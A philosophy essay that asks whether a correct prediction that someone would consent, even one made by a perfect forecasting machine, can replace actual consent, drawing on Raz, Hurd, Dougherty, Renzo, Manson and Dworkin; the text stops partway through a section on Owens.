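# Consent as a normative power, and whether predicted consent can replace it

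## What consent does, and what it means to predict it

In moral philosophy and in law, a person who consents releases someone else from a duty. Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, calls this permissive consent and places it at the centre of sexual and medical ethics, but it works the same way in small matters. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, begins with a traveller who is about to miss a flight and asks to borrow a friend's car. Driving off in it before she agrees would wrong her, but once she says yes it does not, because he no longer has a duty to her to leave the car alone.

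People often act without such a yes because they believe the other person would give it if asked. A neighbour takes a ladder from an open garage, or a doctor treats an unconscious patient as she thinks the patient would choose. These beliefs are often correct, but whether a correct belief can replace the person's own consent depends on what consent does.

### Duties to a person

The owner of the car has what the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld called a claim, or claim-right. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* defines the term, A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. The "something" can be an omission, such as not taking a car. The duty is owed to a particular person. An employer owes the duty to pay wages to the employee, and wrongs the employee by keeping the money. A property owner has such claims against everyone else. Before the traveller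 asked, every other person had a duty to the owner not to take her car. After she says yes, everyone except the traveller still has that duty. The traveller now has what Hohfeld called a privilege, which means that he has no duty to her not to take the car.

Breaching a duty of this kind wrongs the person who holds the claim, even if it doesn't harm them. In *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis*, Healey (2017) discusses a case from the philosopher Arthur Ripstein in which a stranger lets himself into someone's empty house and naps in the bed. His keys don't damage the locks, he brings lint-free pyjamas and a hairnet, and he leaves everything clean. The owner is no worse off, yet the stranger has wronged him. It is at least as common for people to be harmed without being wronged. If the car's owner spends a miserable week on the bus because she lent it out, the loan has harmed her,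 but the traveller breached no duty to her by driving it away.

Philosophers disagree about why the nap is a wrong at all. David Owens appeals to people's interest in controlling what counts as wronging them. Healey doubts that this explains much and sketches an alternative based on T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if principles nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. People's interests in privacy and in running their own lives give them good reason to reject any principle that lets strangers use their beds, so they can expect strangers to keep out. A stranger who comes in anyway wrongs them, even if none of their interests suffers on that occasion. On both explanations, an act can wrong someone without harming them. This matters for prediction because acting on a correct prediction that someone would agree will very often do them no harm.

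Consent also has limits. Renzo points out that even if the owner agrees, taking her car can be wrong all things considered, because the traveller's trip may be trivial and her family may badly need the car. She can waive only duties that others have to her, and her consent need not waive all of those. Healey gives the example of a surgeon who operates with the patient's free and informed consent but still wrongs him by violating a fiduciary duty, the special duty of loyalty that a professional has to a client. So anyone who thinks that a prediction can replace consent needs to show only that it removes the particular duty that consent would have removed, not that the act is wise or kind.

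### Changing duties by saying so

The owner's ability to release the traveller is a normative power. In Hohfeld's scheme, a power is an ability to change one's own or another person's claims, duties and privileges. An owner can waive her claim for one person, abandon the thing or transfer the claim to someone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that ownership also includes an immunity, which means that nobody else can do any of these things for her.

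Hohfeld was writing about law. MacCormick and Raz (1972), in *Voluntary Obligations and Normative Powers*, debated whether an account of promising also needs the notion of a power. Joseph Raz thought that it did, but that the notion first had to be defined more narrowly, because too many acts change people's duties. Someone who moves house acquires duties to new neighbours, and someone who slaps a man acquires a duty to apologise and make amends. Lewinsohn (2024), in *The ‘natural unintelligibility’ of normative powers*, adds examples from the philosopher H. A. Prichard, including fathering a child and misleading a person, which creates a duty to correct the mistake. In all these cases the agent changes an ordinary fact, and a duty follows from the new fact. Chang (2020), in *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, compares them to a boulder that falls onto a path and so gives walkers a reason to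 swerve, though the boulder has no power over the walkers.

One of Raz's two conditions for a normative power is that it must work "normatively, not causally". A man who persuades his wife to give him all her property causes the gift, but the power to make it is hers, because her act transfers the property.

Under Raz's other condition, an act exercises a legal power only if one of the law's reasons for giving it effect is that people can generally be expected to do that sort of thing only when they want the effect. Signing a deed meets this test because there is hardly any other reason to sign one. Moving house fails it, even when someone moves in order to change their legal position, because people often move for other reasons. Raz rejected a simpler definition, on which a normative power is an ability to change duties by an act done with the intention of changing them. That works as a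 short gloss, but the person who moves house to change their legal position has such an intention without exercising a power, and other people make a binding contract without realising that they have done so.

Outside the law, where there may be no institution whose reasons one could consult, Raz appealed to whatever justifies the change in duties. In his latest formulation, which Chang quotes, an act exercises a normative power if it changes duties or rights because it is desirable, all things considered, that the person be able to make that change by that act. In the car example, the owner's yes releases the traveller because it is good that owners can release people by saying yes.

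Only the ability has to be desirable, then, so people are free to use it badly. Raz's example from 1972 is a father's command to his teenage son to be home before midnight. If parents have authority in such matters, the son ought to be home by then, whether or not midnight is a sensible hour. Similarly, an owner's decision to lend her car is valid even if it is foolish, and so is her refusal, even if she has a silly reason or none.

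The literature usually discusses consent alongside promising, commanding and forgiving. A promise gives the promiser a new duty and a command gives one to somebody else, whereas consent removes a duty. Forgiveness comes after a wrong, but consent has to come before the act. Renzo argues that nobody can give or withdraw consent to what has already happened, because if they could, people could never be sure, when acting, that they were not doing wrong. An owner who comes home to find her car gone can forgive the traveller but can no longer consent. A promise seems to need a hearer who understands it, but forgiveness apparently does not. Chang imagines someone alone on a deathbed who forgives an old enemy, perhaps already dead, and so gains a reason to see him in a different light.

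Raz's theory has critics. Murphy (2025), who sides with David Hume's view of promising as an artificial convention, concedes that Raz's account is now perhaps the prevalent one among philosophers. Lewinsohn argues, against Raz, that a rational and well-informed person can exercise a normative power only by relying on social conventions that give the act its meaning. Chang objects that powers explained in Raz's way give people no special freedom over their reasons, beyond what they have in throwing a punch or having a child. These disagreements are about what explains the change in duties. Philosophers agree, as Renzo says, that the owner's yes releases the traveller.

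### What it takes to give consent

Consent must be valid to release anyone from a duty. Dougherty lists the usual questions about validity: how well informed, how free and how competent the person must be. A small child is not competent to consent, and someone held at gunpoint is not free to refuse. If the traveller says he is driving to the airport but plans to sell the car, the owner has not consented to the sale. Predicting that she would agree if someone frightened or deceived her is no use to the traveller, because a prediction can stand in for her consent only if it is a prediction that she would consent validly.

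In *Giving Consent*, Schaber (2025) still treats what a person must do to consent as an open question. On the mental-state account, a mental act or attitude is enough, and speaking only lets others know that rights and duties have changed. Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan hold this view, and for them the relevant act is roughly waiving one's claim in one's own mind. Heidi Hurd also holds it. In *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996), she writes that people create and cancel rights and duties "by sheer exercise of will". She argues that a mental state suffices for prima facie consent, without any observable conduct, and that youth, insanity or duress can then deprive that consent of moral force.

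The communicative account requires outward behaviour that expresses the decision, at least when the stakes are high. Nodding or opening a door can be enough. Owens, Dougherty and Raz hold this view, on which an owner who has silently decided to lend her car has not yet consented. Some proponents, including Victor Tadros, require only an attempt to communicate, so an email lost in a spam filter would still count. Private law also tends to require communication. Essert (2016) argues in *Legal Powers in Private Law* that people exercise legal powers by communicating an intention to change the legal situation, and he criticises Raz's definition because it also covers silently forming an intention.

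Both accounts require the owner to have actually made up her mind, and one also requires her to have shown it. A person who has never considered the matter has not consented on either account, even if she would agree at once if asked.

### Four uses of a forecast

Predicted consent is a forecast, by a person or a machine, that someone would consent if asked. The forecast is about hypothetical consent, which is the fact, if it is one, that the person would consent under certain conditions. A traveller who has not asked for the car might use such a forecast in several ways, most of them fairly uncontroversial.

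He might treat it as evidence that the owner has already consented. She promised to think about it overnight and nearly always says yes to friends, so by now she has probably decided to say yes. Renzo clarifies this use with two imaginary devices. The first detects desires without error. Even if it shows that the owner would like her friend to have the car, the friend must still wait, because she may decide not to authorise what she wants. The second lights up when she forms the mental state of waiving her claim. Once it does, Renzo sees no reason why the friend should not take the car. Defenders of the communicative account would object that she has not told anybody. But even for Renzo, the owner gives permission by exercising her will, and the light is only a sign that she has done so.

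Renzo is stricter about inferences from a person's character or habits. If the owner had decided against the loan on a whim, the traveller would still have drawn the same conclusion from her past generosity, so he is not responding to what she actually decided. Renzo holds this view even if such inferences were right more often in the long run than reading signs. He argues that autonomy is primarily a value to respect in the case at hand, and that a better average does not make up for disregarding someone's decision. This seems a good reply to a forecaster who relies on general patterns, but it has less force against one who could also foresee the whims.

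A belief about consent can also serve as an excuse. Hurd separates wrongdoing from culpability. A defendant may have done what the law forbids, because the other person did not consent, and still escape liability because he reasonably believed that she did. Conversely, someone who goes ahead with no good reason to think the other person consents, when in fact she does, may be culpable without having done the wrong, and the criminal law would typically treat him as guilty of an attempt at most. The excuse of reasonable belief requires a mistake about actual consent. The traveller who correctly says "I knew you would say yes" has made no such mistake, because he knew he had not asked. If his prediction was enough to release him from his duty, he needs no excuse. If it was not, he can hardly claim that he thought she had agreed.

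Sometimes nobody can ask for consent. Renzo discusses an example from the philosopher Mollie Gerver in which a hurricane will destroy a porch unless somebody reinforces it. The owner is abroad and cannot get a message to his neighbour Katya, who would have to enter his property to do the work. She knows that people generally care a great deal about their porches, so she infers that he has waived his right to keep her out, or at least would like to. Renzo allows that where consent cannot be given, it might well be permissible to rely on reasonable expectations of what the other person would authorise. But he thinks it is a mistake to call this acting with consent, because Katya would infer the same thing if the owner had decided, for reasons of his own, to forbid it. Her justification seems to rest on the coming damage and the fact that the owner cannot be reached, while her prediction indicates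 which course he would favour. If she could phone him in time, most of that justification would disappear.

The disputed claim is that a prediction of consent can replace consent. Suppose the traveller takes the car without asking its owner, who is in the next room. There is no emergency, and he has made no mistake. He knows that she would consent freely and with all the relevant facts if he asked. Her consent would have ended his duty to leave the car alone. According to the claim, the fact that she would have consented ends that duty just as well.

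Nothing in Raz's definition rules this out. The forecast is not the owner's act, so it cannot be an exercise of her power, and her immunity prevents anyone else from exercising that power for her. A defender of prediction can accept this, because duties also change when ordinary facts change. Perhaps the traveller's duty was only ever a duty not to take the car from an owner who would refuse him. Her readiness to agree would then be another fact on which the duty depends, like the boulder on the path, and knocking at her door would only have confirmed what he already knew. The proposal is appealing because it gives the owner the outcome she would have chosen. But if the duty has that form, then, oddly, an owner who would agree never had a claim against this traveller, and her saying yes does not release him from any duty.

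## A willing person who says nothing

Both accounts of consent require a person to have made up their mind. They differ over someone who has done so but keeps it to herself. Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016), in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, discuss a woman called Sue who wants to have sex with Sam. She also hopes for a lasting relationship and fears he will think less of her if he learns she is willing. So when he makes advances, she gives him no encouragement and resists with some force. He goes ahead, and she is glad that he did.

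Alexander and colleagues conclude that Sam did not wrong her. If he believed there was a serious risk that she was unwilling, he acted culpably, and the law might punish him for attempted sexual assault. But on their view he had her consent, even though she deliberately hid it from him.

This verdict is hard to accept because Sue resists rather than just keeping quiet. Dougherty (2019) rejects the verdict in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment* but offers his opponents a milder case. Sid and Sara are both inexperienced and shy. Each is willing if the other is, and each intends to make no complaint, but neither manages to say so. Sid assumes Sara would tell him if she were unwilling, and they have sex. Dougherty thinks her silence is too ambiguous to count as consent, so on his view Sid acted without her consent.

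Sid is right about what Sara has decided. If that is not enough, being right about a decision nobody has made can hardly be enough. If it is enough, a forecaster still has to explain why it doesn't matter that the person whose consent is predicted has made no decision.

### What a willing mind contains

Philosophers who locate consent in the mind disagree about which mental state or act it is. Hurd thinks that to consent to an act is to intend that the other person do it. Alexander (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent (II)*, replies that nobody can intend another person's act, and that people are often relieved when someone doesn't use the permission they gave. A car owner who says yes to the traveller but hopes he takes a taxi has consented, though she hardly intends him to drive away.

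Peter Westen prefers to speak of acquiescence. Hurd (2005) quotes three forms of it in *Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?*, a review of Westen's book *The Logic of Consent*. A person may simply desire the act, prefer it to the alternatives in the circumstances, or be so indifferent that she lets others decide whether it happens. Westen accepts that someone who gives in to a threat acquiesces in this sense, though not freely enough to give the other person a legal defence. Hurd objects that coerced consent is not consent at all, because it gives the person making the threat no right to do anything.

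Alexander thinks acquiescence is too weak to count as consent, since people acquiesce in things they object to but can't stop. He thinks consenting means forgoing one's moral complaint about the act, which requires some idea of rights and wrongs. Ferzan (2016), in *Consent, Culpability, and the Law of Rape*, worries that people seldom think about their rights this way. If she sees a neighbour walking across her lawn and thinks "that is okay with me", he does not wrong her, even if she never tells him.

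Ferzan leaves the exact description of this mental act for later, but that description matters for prediction. A person forms an intention, waives a complaint or decides that something is okay at a particular time. Westen calls his three states forms of choosing, yet someone can have a desire, or be indifferent, for years without thinking about it.

### Autonomy and the unspoken decision

The main argument for the mental-state account comes from autonomy. Hurd reasons that consent has its force because it is an autonomous choice, and since such a choice is a state of mind, consent must be one too. Manson (2016) reports in *Permissive consent* that Hurd accepts the implication, arguing that a person too severely disabled to communicate by any means can still give consent, even if nobody will ever know of it.

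Ferzan adds that the mental-state account fits people's experience of being wronged. She compares two people who wake to a partner's unexpected touch and say nothing. One welcomes the touch, while the other does not want it but is too panicked to speak, and only the second feels wronged. She also cites *People v. Bink*, a New York case from 1981. A prisoner had reported another inmate for forcing him into sexual acts. He refused protection and asked the police to watch the next incident, and the court held that his willingness ruled out a conviction for rape. Ferzan infers that the prisoner did not feel wronged. That seems doubtful, because a man who lets an attacker go ahead to have him caught may still feel wronged.

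Even if the experience of being wronged does follow the person's decision, the argument from autonomy is incomplete. Alexander and colleagues agree that a promise is not binding until the promiser communicates it. But as Renzo points out, Ferzan derives the power to promise from autonomy as well. Autonomy therefore can't show by itself that people exercise a power in the mind alone, and the argument needs another reason to treat consent differently from promising.

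Alexander and Ferzan compare consent to abandoning property. In Alexander's example, which Dougherty quotes, Jane is tired of her lawn mower and leaves it in her driveway, intending never to reclaim it. Jim takes it, believing he is stealing it. Alexander would convict him of attempted theft at most, because the mower had no owner once Jane decided to give it up. If Jane can end her rights over a mower by a silent decision, she might also be able to end another person's duty not to touch her in the same way.

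Dougherty replies with an example. Harriet leaves her scarf at Ian's party, and he messages her to say so. She decides that it isn't worth the journey and doesn't answer. Later she thinks that she was being lazy and asks when she can collect it. She is asking for her own scarf, not for a favour. But abandonment is final, so if her silent decision had been enough to abandon the scarf, it would no longer be hers. Dougherty concludes that people have more control over their property if they can change their minds until they have shown what they decided. He adds that American law requires an act of relinquishment as well as an intention, although Ferzan regards this as a precaution about evidence.

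The scarf case is a good objection to the claim about abandonment, but it applies less well to consent, because people can usually withdraw consent before anyone acts on it. An owner who has silently agreed to a loan can silently change her mind, so she keeps the control that Harriet would have lost. Manson objects to the comparison for a different reason, which is that abandoning a thing gives up one's rights over it in general, whereas consent allows a particular person to do a particular thing. Renzo thinks both sides are arguing in a circle, because each compares consent to a power that already works the way that side wants consent to work.

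### Why some philosophers require an outward act

Dougherty compares consent to releasing someone from a promise. Suppose a friend has promised to help you paint your flat on Saturday, and you privately decide that you can manage alone. He is still bound to come until you tell him. Dougherty sees no reason why releasing someone from other duties should be easier. Renzo answers that the duties may differ. Many philosophers think that a promise binds only if the other person accepts it, while consent needs no acceptance, and this might explain why only promising requires communication.

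Dougherty also argues that consent should leave both people believing that the permission exists, and each assured that the other believes it, which usually takes communication. Renzo replies that partners, siblings or close friends can sometimes tell when the other has decided to allow something, before either has tried to say so. Renzo is right about close friends, but Dougherty's point applies to Sid and Sara, who each hope that the other is willing but have no assurance of it.

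Alexander and colleagues object that Dougherty's view has an unfair consequence. If consent must be communicated, then Sam had no consent and knew it, just like a man who has sex with a woman he knows to be unwilling. Dougherty would apparently have to treat the two men as equally culpable.

Dougherty replies that some impermissible acts are much worse than others. Stealing a pear and murdering someone are both impermissible, but murder is far worse. Sid's act was also impermissible, but much less bad than having sex with someone against her will. The criminal law could make Sid's act a lesser offence or ignore it, as it ignores many broken promises. Dougherty concedes that the gravest sexual offences depend on the victim's unwillingness, so a lack of communicated consent is not enough for them.

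This reply would also explain why acting on a correct prediction can seem harmless. Taking a car from an owner who would gladly have lent it is much less serious than taking it from one who would have refused, but it doesn't follow that the borrower was entitled to take it.

Manson argues that nobody can consent in the mind alone, and he takes his main idea from the philosopher David Enoch. If two people are walking under an umbrella and one says that the rain has stopped, the remark gives the other a reason to put the umbrella down, but only by telling her that the weather is dry. She already had reason not to carry an open umbrella in dry weather. By contrast, when a colonel orders an attack, he intends to give the soldiers a duty, intends them to recognise that intention, and intends their duty to depend on their recognising it. Calling off the attack works in the same way, except that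 it removes a duty.

Manson holds that consent has the same structure as calling off an order. To consent is to do something with the aim that another person will recognise it as a release. Nobody can pursue that aim without giving the other person something to recognise. A silent decision to let someone borrow a car is therefore only a decision to consent, just as a colonel's silent decision to attack is not yet an order.

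The recipient need not find out about the consent. In another of Manson's examples, the owner of a motorcycle leaves a friend a note saying that he may ride it. The friend takes it without having seen the note. Manson says that he is blameworthy but has not wronged the owner, because she had already done her part.

The example from Manson that bears most on prediction is a surgeon whose patient has signed a consent form. The surgeon thanks her and says he will take this information into account when he considers whether he may operate. His reply is absurd because the patient has already settled whether he may. Hurd could agree and add that her decision settled it, while her signature reported that decision. But a forecast of what a patient would decide is information a surgeon could take into account, and it does not settle on her behalf whether he may operate.

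Manson also gives a milder version of Sue's case. A woman has decided to let a suitor kiss her hand, but when he asks, she says no because a richer suitor is watching. He kisses it anyway. Manson thinks he wrongs her, since her refusal should be decisive. On the mental-state account, he is blameworthy but does not wrong her, because she had privately given up her objection. Manson seems right about this woman and about Sue, who both made it plain that the man should stop. His example is less relevant to Sara, who never refused anything.

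Victor Tadros requires less for consent than Manson or Dougherty. *On Wrongs and Crimes* (Dougherty 2018) sets out Tadros's argument. Tadros thinks that the main function of duties is to constrain people's reasoning about what to do, so releasing someone from a duty means trying to change how he may reason. He can't take account of a release he hasn't heard of, and nobody can intend what she believes to be impossible, so a person consents only if she tries to communicate. On this view, a woman who mistakenly believes she is telepathic could consent by mental effort alone, so Dougherty counts the view as a sophisticated mental account.

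Dougherty objects that Ferzan might see someone about to cross her lawn, be unable to call out, and decide that it is okay with her. On her own theory, she would then be trying to consent without trying to affect anyone's reasoning. Tadros might mean instead that people should be able to find out what their duties are. But a failed attempt to communicate leaves them just as ignorant as silence does, so this concern would support requiring the message to get through.

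Tadros objects that such a requirement would give people less control, since a spam filter could prevent them from consenting. Dougherty replies that the requirement does weaken people's ability to make sure they are consenting when they want to, but leaves intact their ability to make sure they are *not* consenting, because nobody could consent without trying to.

### A father watching a security camera

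Renzo rejects Tadros's requirement. He imagines a father who sees on a security camera that his estranged son is about to take money from his car. The father can't get a message to him. He doesn't want his son to become a thief or to be the victim of a theft himself, so he silently waives his claim that his son leave the money alone. If the police catch the son, the father can honestly tell them that it was not stealing.

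Some philosophers would say that the father has forgiven his son. Renzo replies that there is no theft to forgive, because the waiver came first. He admits that intuitions about the case will differ, so he argues from what makes the power to consent worth having. People want control over what others owe them, and the father has more control if he can decide whether this act wrongs him. If he would rather keep his complaint, he can withhold his consent.

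Still, the son took no notice of his father's decision. Consent normally guides what other people do, whereas this father adjusted his own will to what his son was going to do anyway. Renzo therefore calls the father's consent "defective". It removes the duty, and the father has no further claim against his son, but the son may still owe an apology, an explanation or even the return of the money. Renzo compares the father to a general who orders a charge to save face because his troops are about to charge without orders. The order is binding, but it didn't guide the troops.

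Hurd and Alexander could say that the son owes an apology simply because he tried to steal. Renzo answers by changing the story so that the son needs the money to prevent a tragedy. The son is then not culpable, but he still owes his father an explanation. That seems true, though someone who rejects defective consent could say that anyone who takes another person's money in an emergency should explain why.

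On Renzo's theory, Sue's consent would be defective at best, because Sam was not responding to any decision of hers. Renzo also holds that people can't give or revoke consent while they intentionally mislead others about whether they have decided to give it. Otherwise they could turn other people into wrongdoers just by lying. Sue set out to mislead Sam, so by this rule she seems not to have consented at all.

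The father actually waives his claim. If he had been asleep, he would not have waived it, even if it was certain that he would have done so had he been watching. The son would then have been a thief, and the father could only have forgiven him in the morning. Renzo accepts that a person can consent without communicating it or anyone noticing, but even he requires that the person actually consent.

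In *The Case for Consent Pluralism*, Keiser (2022) thinks that each side has found a different duty. The first is a duty not to do certain things to people against their will, and a person's willingness removes it. The second is a duty not to take an unjustified risk of doing such things, and it usually lasts until the person signals that she is willing. Similarly, someone who fires into a crowd acts wrongly even if he hits nobody. On this view, Sam did not act against Sue's will, but he wronged her by taking an unjustified risk of doing so.

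Alexander and colleagues would reply that gambling made Sam culpable without making him a wrongdoer. Keiser answers that it can do both. Someone who fires a partly loaded gun at another person's head, not knowing whether it will go off, wrongs her even if it doesn't, and she is entitled to hold him to account. This argument explains very well why silence matters between strangers, who have little other evidence of what each other wants. But it makes communication important mainly as evidence, so communication would matter much less if people had better evidence.

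### A machine that reads minds

A perfect mind-reading machine, such as Renzo's light for detecting consent, would supply that evidence. On the mental-state account, the owner's silent decision releases the traveller even if the light fails, but the traveller would then have no way to know he had been released. If the light works, he takes no risk, so the duty not to gamble that Keiser describes no longer applies either.

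Defenders of the communicative account do not count the light as communication. As Renzo notes, they think of communication as something that speaker and listener do together. A light that comes on by itself is more like sweat, which shows that a person is hot although he isn't telling anyone. It would be different if the owner knew about the device and thought "yes" in order to turn the light on for the other person. Manson allows people to consent with a nod or a gesture, and this would presumably count too.

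Now suppose that the machine makes forecasts instead, and that they are never wrong. At nine in the morning it predicts that the owner will agree if the traveller asks her at noon. At nine she is thinking about breakfast and has not waived anything, so a consent detector would find no consent. The traveller therefore lacks consent on either account, and philosophers who disagree about Sara should agree about this case.

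If the traveller takes the car at nine, he will have no reason to ask for it at noon, and the owner may never decide whether to lend it. The machine correctly predicted that she would have agreed if he had asked, but she performed no act of consent for it to report.

Dougherty considers a case close to one in which a later decision makes an earlier act permissible. Bill asks Sally on Monday whether he can borrow her car on Wednesday. She emails him on Tuesday to say yes, but he doesn't read the email until Thursday. Dougherty draws on Hallie Liberto's theory that a promise can bind the promiser before the other person receives it, as long as he eventually does. If consent works in the same way, Bill's reading the email on Thursday could make it true that he was permitted to use the car on Wednesday. But Sally gave her answer before Wednesday and only Bill's reading of it came late, whereas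 the owner in the traveller's case has not sent an answer.

The forecasting machine reads the causes of a decision, which are different from the decision. If the owner is certain to agree at noon, her brain at nine already contains everything that will lead her to agree, but she has not yet agreed, just as a couple who are certain to marry at noon are not already married at nine. A defender of forecasting might say that the machine differs little from the consent detector, because it reads the same brain and just has more calculation to do. To support that claim, the defender needs to find something in the owner's mind at nine that could itself count as her consent.

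### A standing readiness to agree

Suppose the owner has been glad to lend her car to friends for years. She has not thought about it today, but nothing about her would have to change for her to say yes. Perhaps this readiness is already a kind of consent, so a machine that discovers it detects consent after all.

Some definitions come close to treating silent willingness as consent. Westen counts preference and indifference as consent, and both can last for years. For the sake of argument, Keiser uses a simple definition by which a person mentally consents to whatever she does not oppose. By that definition, an owner who does not oppose a loan of her property consents to it even while she is asleep.

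American tort law contains a similar idea. Ferzan quotes an illustration from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of that law, in which a patient agrees to an operation on his nose. He also wants the surgeon to take out his troublesome tonsils but forgets to say so, and the surgeon removes them anyway. The patient's "actual willingness" counts as consent. The illustration is invented, and the legal scholar Kenneth Simons found no actual cases in his survey of the law in which someone had consented without showing it.

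Another owner might have decided last year that her friends could always take her car. Her decision covers friends who are not on her mind today. A mental-state theorist can count it as consent, and a machine that found it would be detecting consent already given. The two owners may look the same from the outside, and a forecaster would expect the same answer from both, but only the second has considered the question and settled it, and she can reopen it.

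There are good reasons to insist on a decision. Manson says that Alexander means an act, not a disposition or a state that might just happen to someone. In Manson's own view, the power to consent is discretionary, so each person decides whether to use it, for whom and for what. Permission to take the seat next to someone on a train does not include permission to borrow her newspaper. A readiness to agree has no such limits of its own. The owner might lend her car for a trip to the airport, for a weekend if the traveller asked nicely, or for a week if he offered to fill the tank. A perfect machine could list her answer to every possible request. If those answers were already consent, the traveller could set the terms of the loan by choosing the most generous one.

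She would also have less control in Dougherty's sense. People can make sure they are not consenting by deciding not to, but they can't decide in the same way to stop being someone who would agree. If readiness were enough, a generous person would be consenting to many things she had never considered, and she could prevent this only by thinking of them in advance and ruling them out.

In *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, Bolinger (2019) describes a world where nobody gives consent. Roughly, a serious act there, such as surgery, is permissible if the person stably and autonomously wants it, and otherwise it wrongs him. Arnold asks Beth to perform an operation that would probably improve his life. She would like to help, but he may be insincere or mistaken about what he wants, and then operating would seriously wrong him and she might owe him compensation. Bolinger concludes that people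 need consent partly to reassure one another, and that communicating it should ordinarily be enough to give permission, whatever the speaker privately intends.

A machine that read desires perfectly would remove Beth's risk, and with it this reason for having consent. But Arnold would be unable to *decide* whether Beth was allowed to operate, except by somehow changing what he wanted. Otherwise he could only check the machine, as she could, to find out.

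A defender of forecasting can still argue that an owner's readiness ends the duty without being consent. Manson himself gives an example of a mental change that ends a duty this way. A remark that deeply offends a woman's religious convictions would wrong her, but once she has quietly lost those convictions it no longer does, even though she has not exercised any power or given anyone permission.

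Whether the comparison works depends on what the duty protects. The duty not to insult the woman's faith protected her attachment to it, and that attachment is gone. If the duty to leave the car alone protects the owner only from loans she would refuse, it has nothing to protect when she would agree. But if, as Owens thinks, it also protects her control over whether taking the car wrongs her, her willingness to agree cannot replace her actual decision.

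## The book its owner would gladly have lent

Someone can be willing to grant a request and still mind if nobody asks. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, reports an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil. A teacher is away from his office. He would happily lend a colleague one of his books if she asked, but he would resent her taking it without his consent.

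Enoch gives the case only one sentence in a footnote, but it is a good test of predicted consent, especially if we set aside doubts about the prediction's accuracy. Suppose the borrower has a machine that predicts people's behavior without error. The colleague who owns the book is at lunch down the corridor with his phone on the table, and she could ask him in ten seconds. She consults the machine instead. It predicts that he would say yes at once, knowing all the relevant facts and under no pressure, so she takes the book.

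### Two predictions about one man

The machine can also predict his resentment. It is already true that he will agree if she asks and that he will be annoyed if she takes the book without asking. A perfect predictor would get both right, since these facts don't conflict: they concern different situations, and she can bring about only one of them.

So she has to decide which of two correct predictions matters, and a more accurate machine would not help her decide. If she considers only the predicted yes, she ignores something else she could know about him.

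The owner's complaint seems to be that it was up to him whether she could have the book, and she went ahead as though it wasn't. He can't be resenting the loss of the book, since he would have lent it. Nor is he complaining that she took a risk, because he can accept from the machine's record that she was certain to be right and still be annoyed.

The colleague's resentment doesn't prove that the borrower wronged him. People resent parking tickets they deserve, and someone easy-going may not resent a real wrong. A defender of prediction could say that he is annoyed out of habit, which formed because guesses about other people often fail. Or perhaps the borrower was only rude. To answer these suggestions, we have to know whether she still had a duty to him when she took the book.

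### Why a power has to be exercised

There is a short argument that she wronged her colleague. He has a claim that other people leave his book alone, and he has the power to release any of them from that duty by consenting. A power changes nobody's duties until its holder exercises it. The machine established that he would have consented if she had asked. But she didn't ask and he didn't consent, so unless something else ended her duty, she wronged him by taking the book.

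Enoch thinks that powers, by their nature, must be exercised to have their normal effect. A thirsty person isn't helped by water that would have been there under other conditions, and a runner doesn't get a medal for a race she would have won under other conditions. He admits that the medal example is not entirely clear-cut. If the winner turns out to have taken drugs, one might say that the runner-up won. But it is at least as natural to say that she didn't win, though she would have if nobody had cheated.

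The machine's perfect accuracy changes only one step of this argument, by removing any doubt that the colleague would say yes. The rest is unchanged, because even a borrower who is certain of the answer has not asked the colleague.

The argument shows only that *consent* did not release the borrower from her duty, and duties can also end without anyone exercising a power. A defender of prediction would therefore do best to accept every step and then claim that the fact that the owner would have said yes ends the duty by itself, without being a kind of consent. The borrower could then no longer say that she had his permission, and she would have to explain how permission he never gave could change what she owed him.

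### A painting and a pack of cards

John Rawls argued for two principles of justice by claiming that rational people would agree on them if they were temporarily ignorant of their own talents, tastes and convictions. Ronald Dworkin objected in his 1973 essay *The Original Position* that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", rather than a weaker sort of contract. His remark is the best known about hypothetical agreements.

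In his example, the owner of a painting does not know its value on Monday and would have sold it for $100 if anybody had offered. On Tuesday he finds out it is valuable. It would be unfair for a court to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the ground that he would have accepted that price on Monday.

Dworkin's argument is persuasive about the painting, but it doesn't quite fit the book. The painting's owner has learned something since Monday and now objects to the sale, and the buyer wants a court to override his objection. The colleague would agree today, knowing everything he needs to know, and the borrower isn't trying to hold him to a bargain. One could therefore accept Dworkin's argument about the painting and still think the borrower may take the book.

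Another of Dworkin's examples is closer to this case. Two people discover in the middle of a poker hand that the deck is a card short. One suggests throwing in the hand, but the other refuses because he knows he is about to win. The first player might say that his opponent would certainly have agreed to do this if asked before the game. Dworkin thinks this is just a way of pointing out that the solution is fair and sensible, and that the hypothetical agreement adds nothing of substance.

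The poker player can argue that his solution is fair without appealing to hypothetical agreement, but the borrower can't justify taking the book without it. Apart from the fact that her colleague would say yes, her only reasons are that she needs the book and he isn't reading it. Those are good reasons for him to lend it to her, but they don't normally entitle anyone to take it. His hypothetical yes therefore has to count for something by itself.

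Dworkin also points out that it matters *why* someone would have agreed. Suppose a player was so keen to play that he would have accepted a rule he disliked if the other player had insisted on it. Insisting would not have been unfair, and the agreement would have been valid. But nobody insisted, so he can say he is lucky the point never came up.

People often agree to favours they would rather not have been asked for. The colleague might find it awkward to turn people down. If the borrower asked him for the book, he would say yes, freely enough for his consent to be valid, and then wish she had gone to the library. The machine correctly predicts that he would consent. But he is lucky if she doesn't ask, because he keeps the book without having to refuse her, and he loses that luck if she treats the prediction as consent.

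Fox (2014) says in *Party to the Hypothetical Contract* that social contract theorists responded to Dworkin by using hypothetical consent only to justify principles, and avoided the question of how it could bind anyone. Fox tries to give it a larger role, suggesting that if someone would consent to a principle, she has reason to think less of herself for violating it. But on this theory, people hold *themselves* to what they would agree to, so it doesn't help a borrower who wants to use somebody else's things.

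### What Owens thinks consent is for

Dworkin's remark doesn't explain why the colleague should care whether he has actually agreed. David Owens offers an explanation in *The possibility of consent* (2011), which starts by separating consent from choice. He holds that people's choices matter because they have an interest in controlling what happens, whereas consent depends on what he calls a permissive interest. He thinks it is good for people that certain acts wrong them by default, and that they can change this by saying so.

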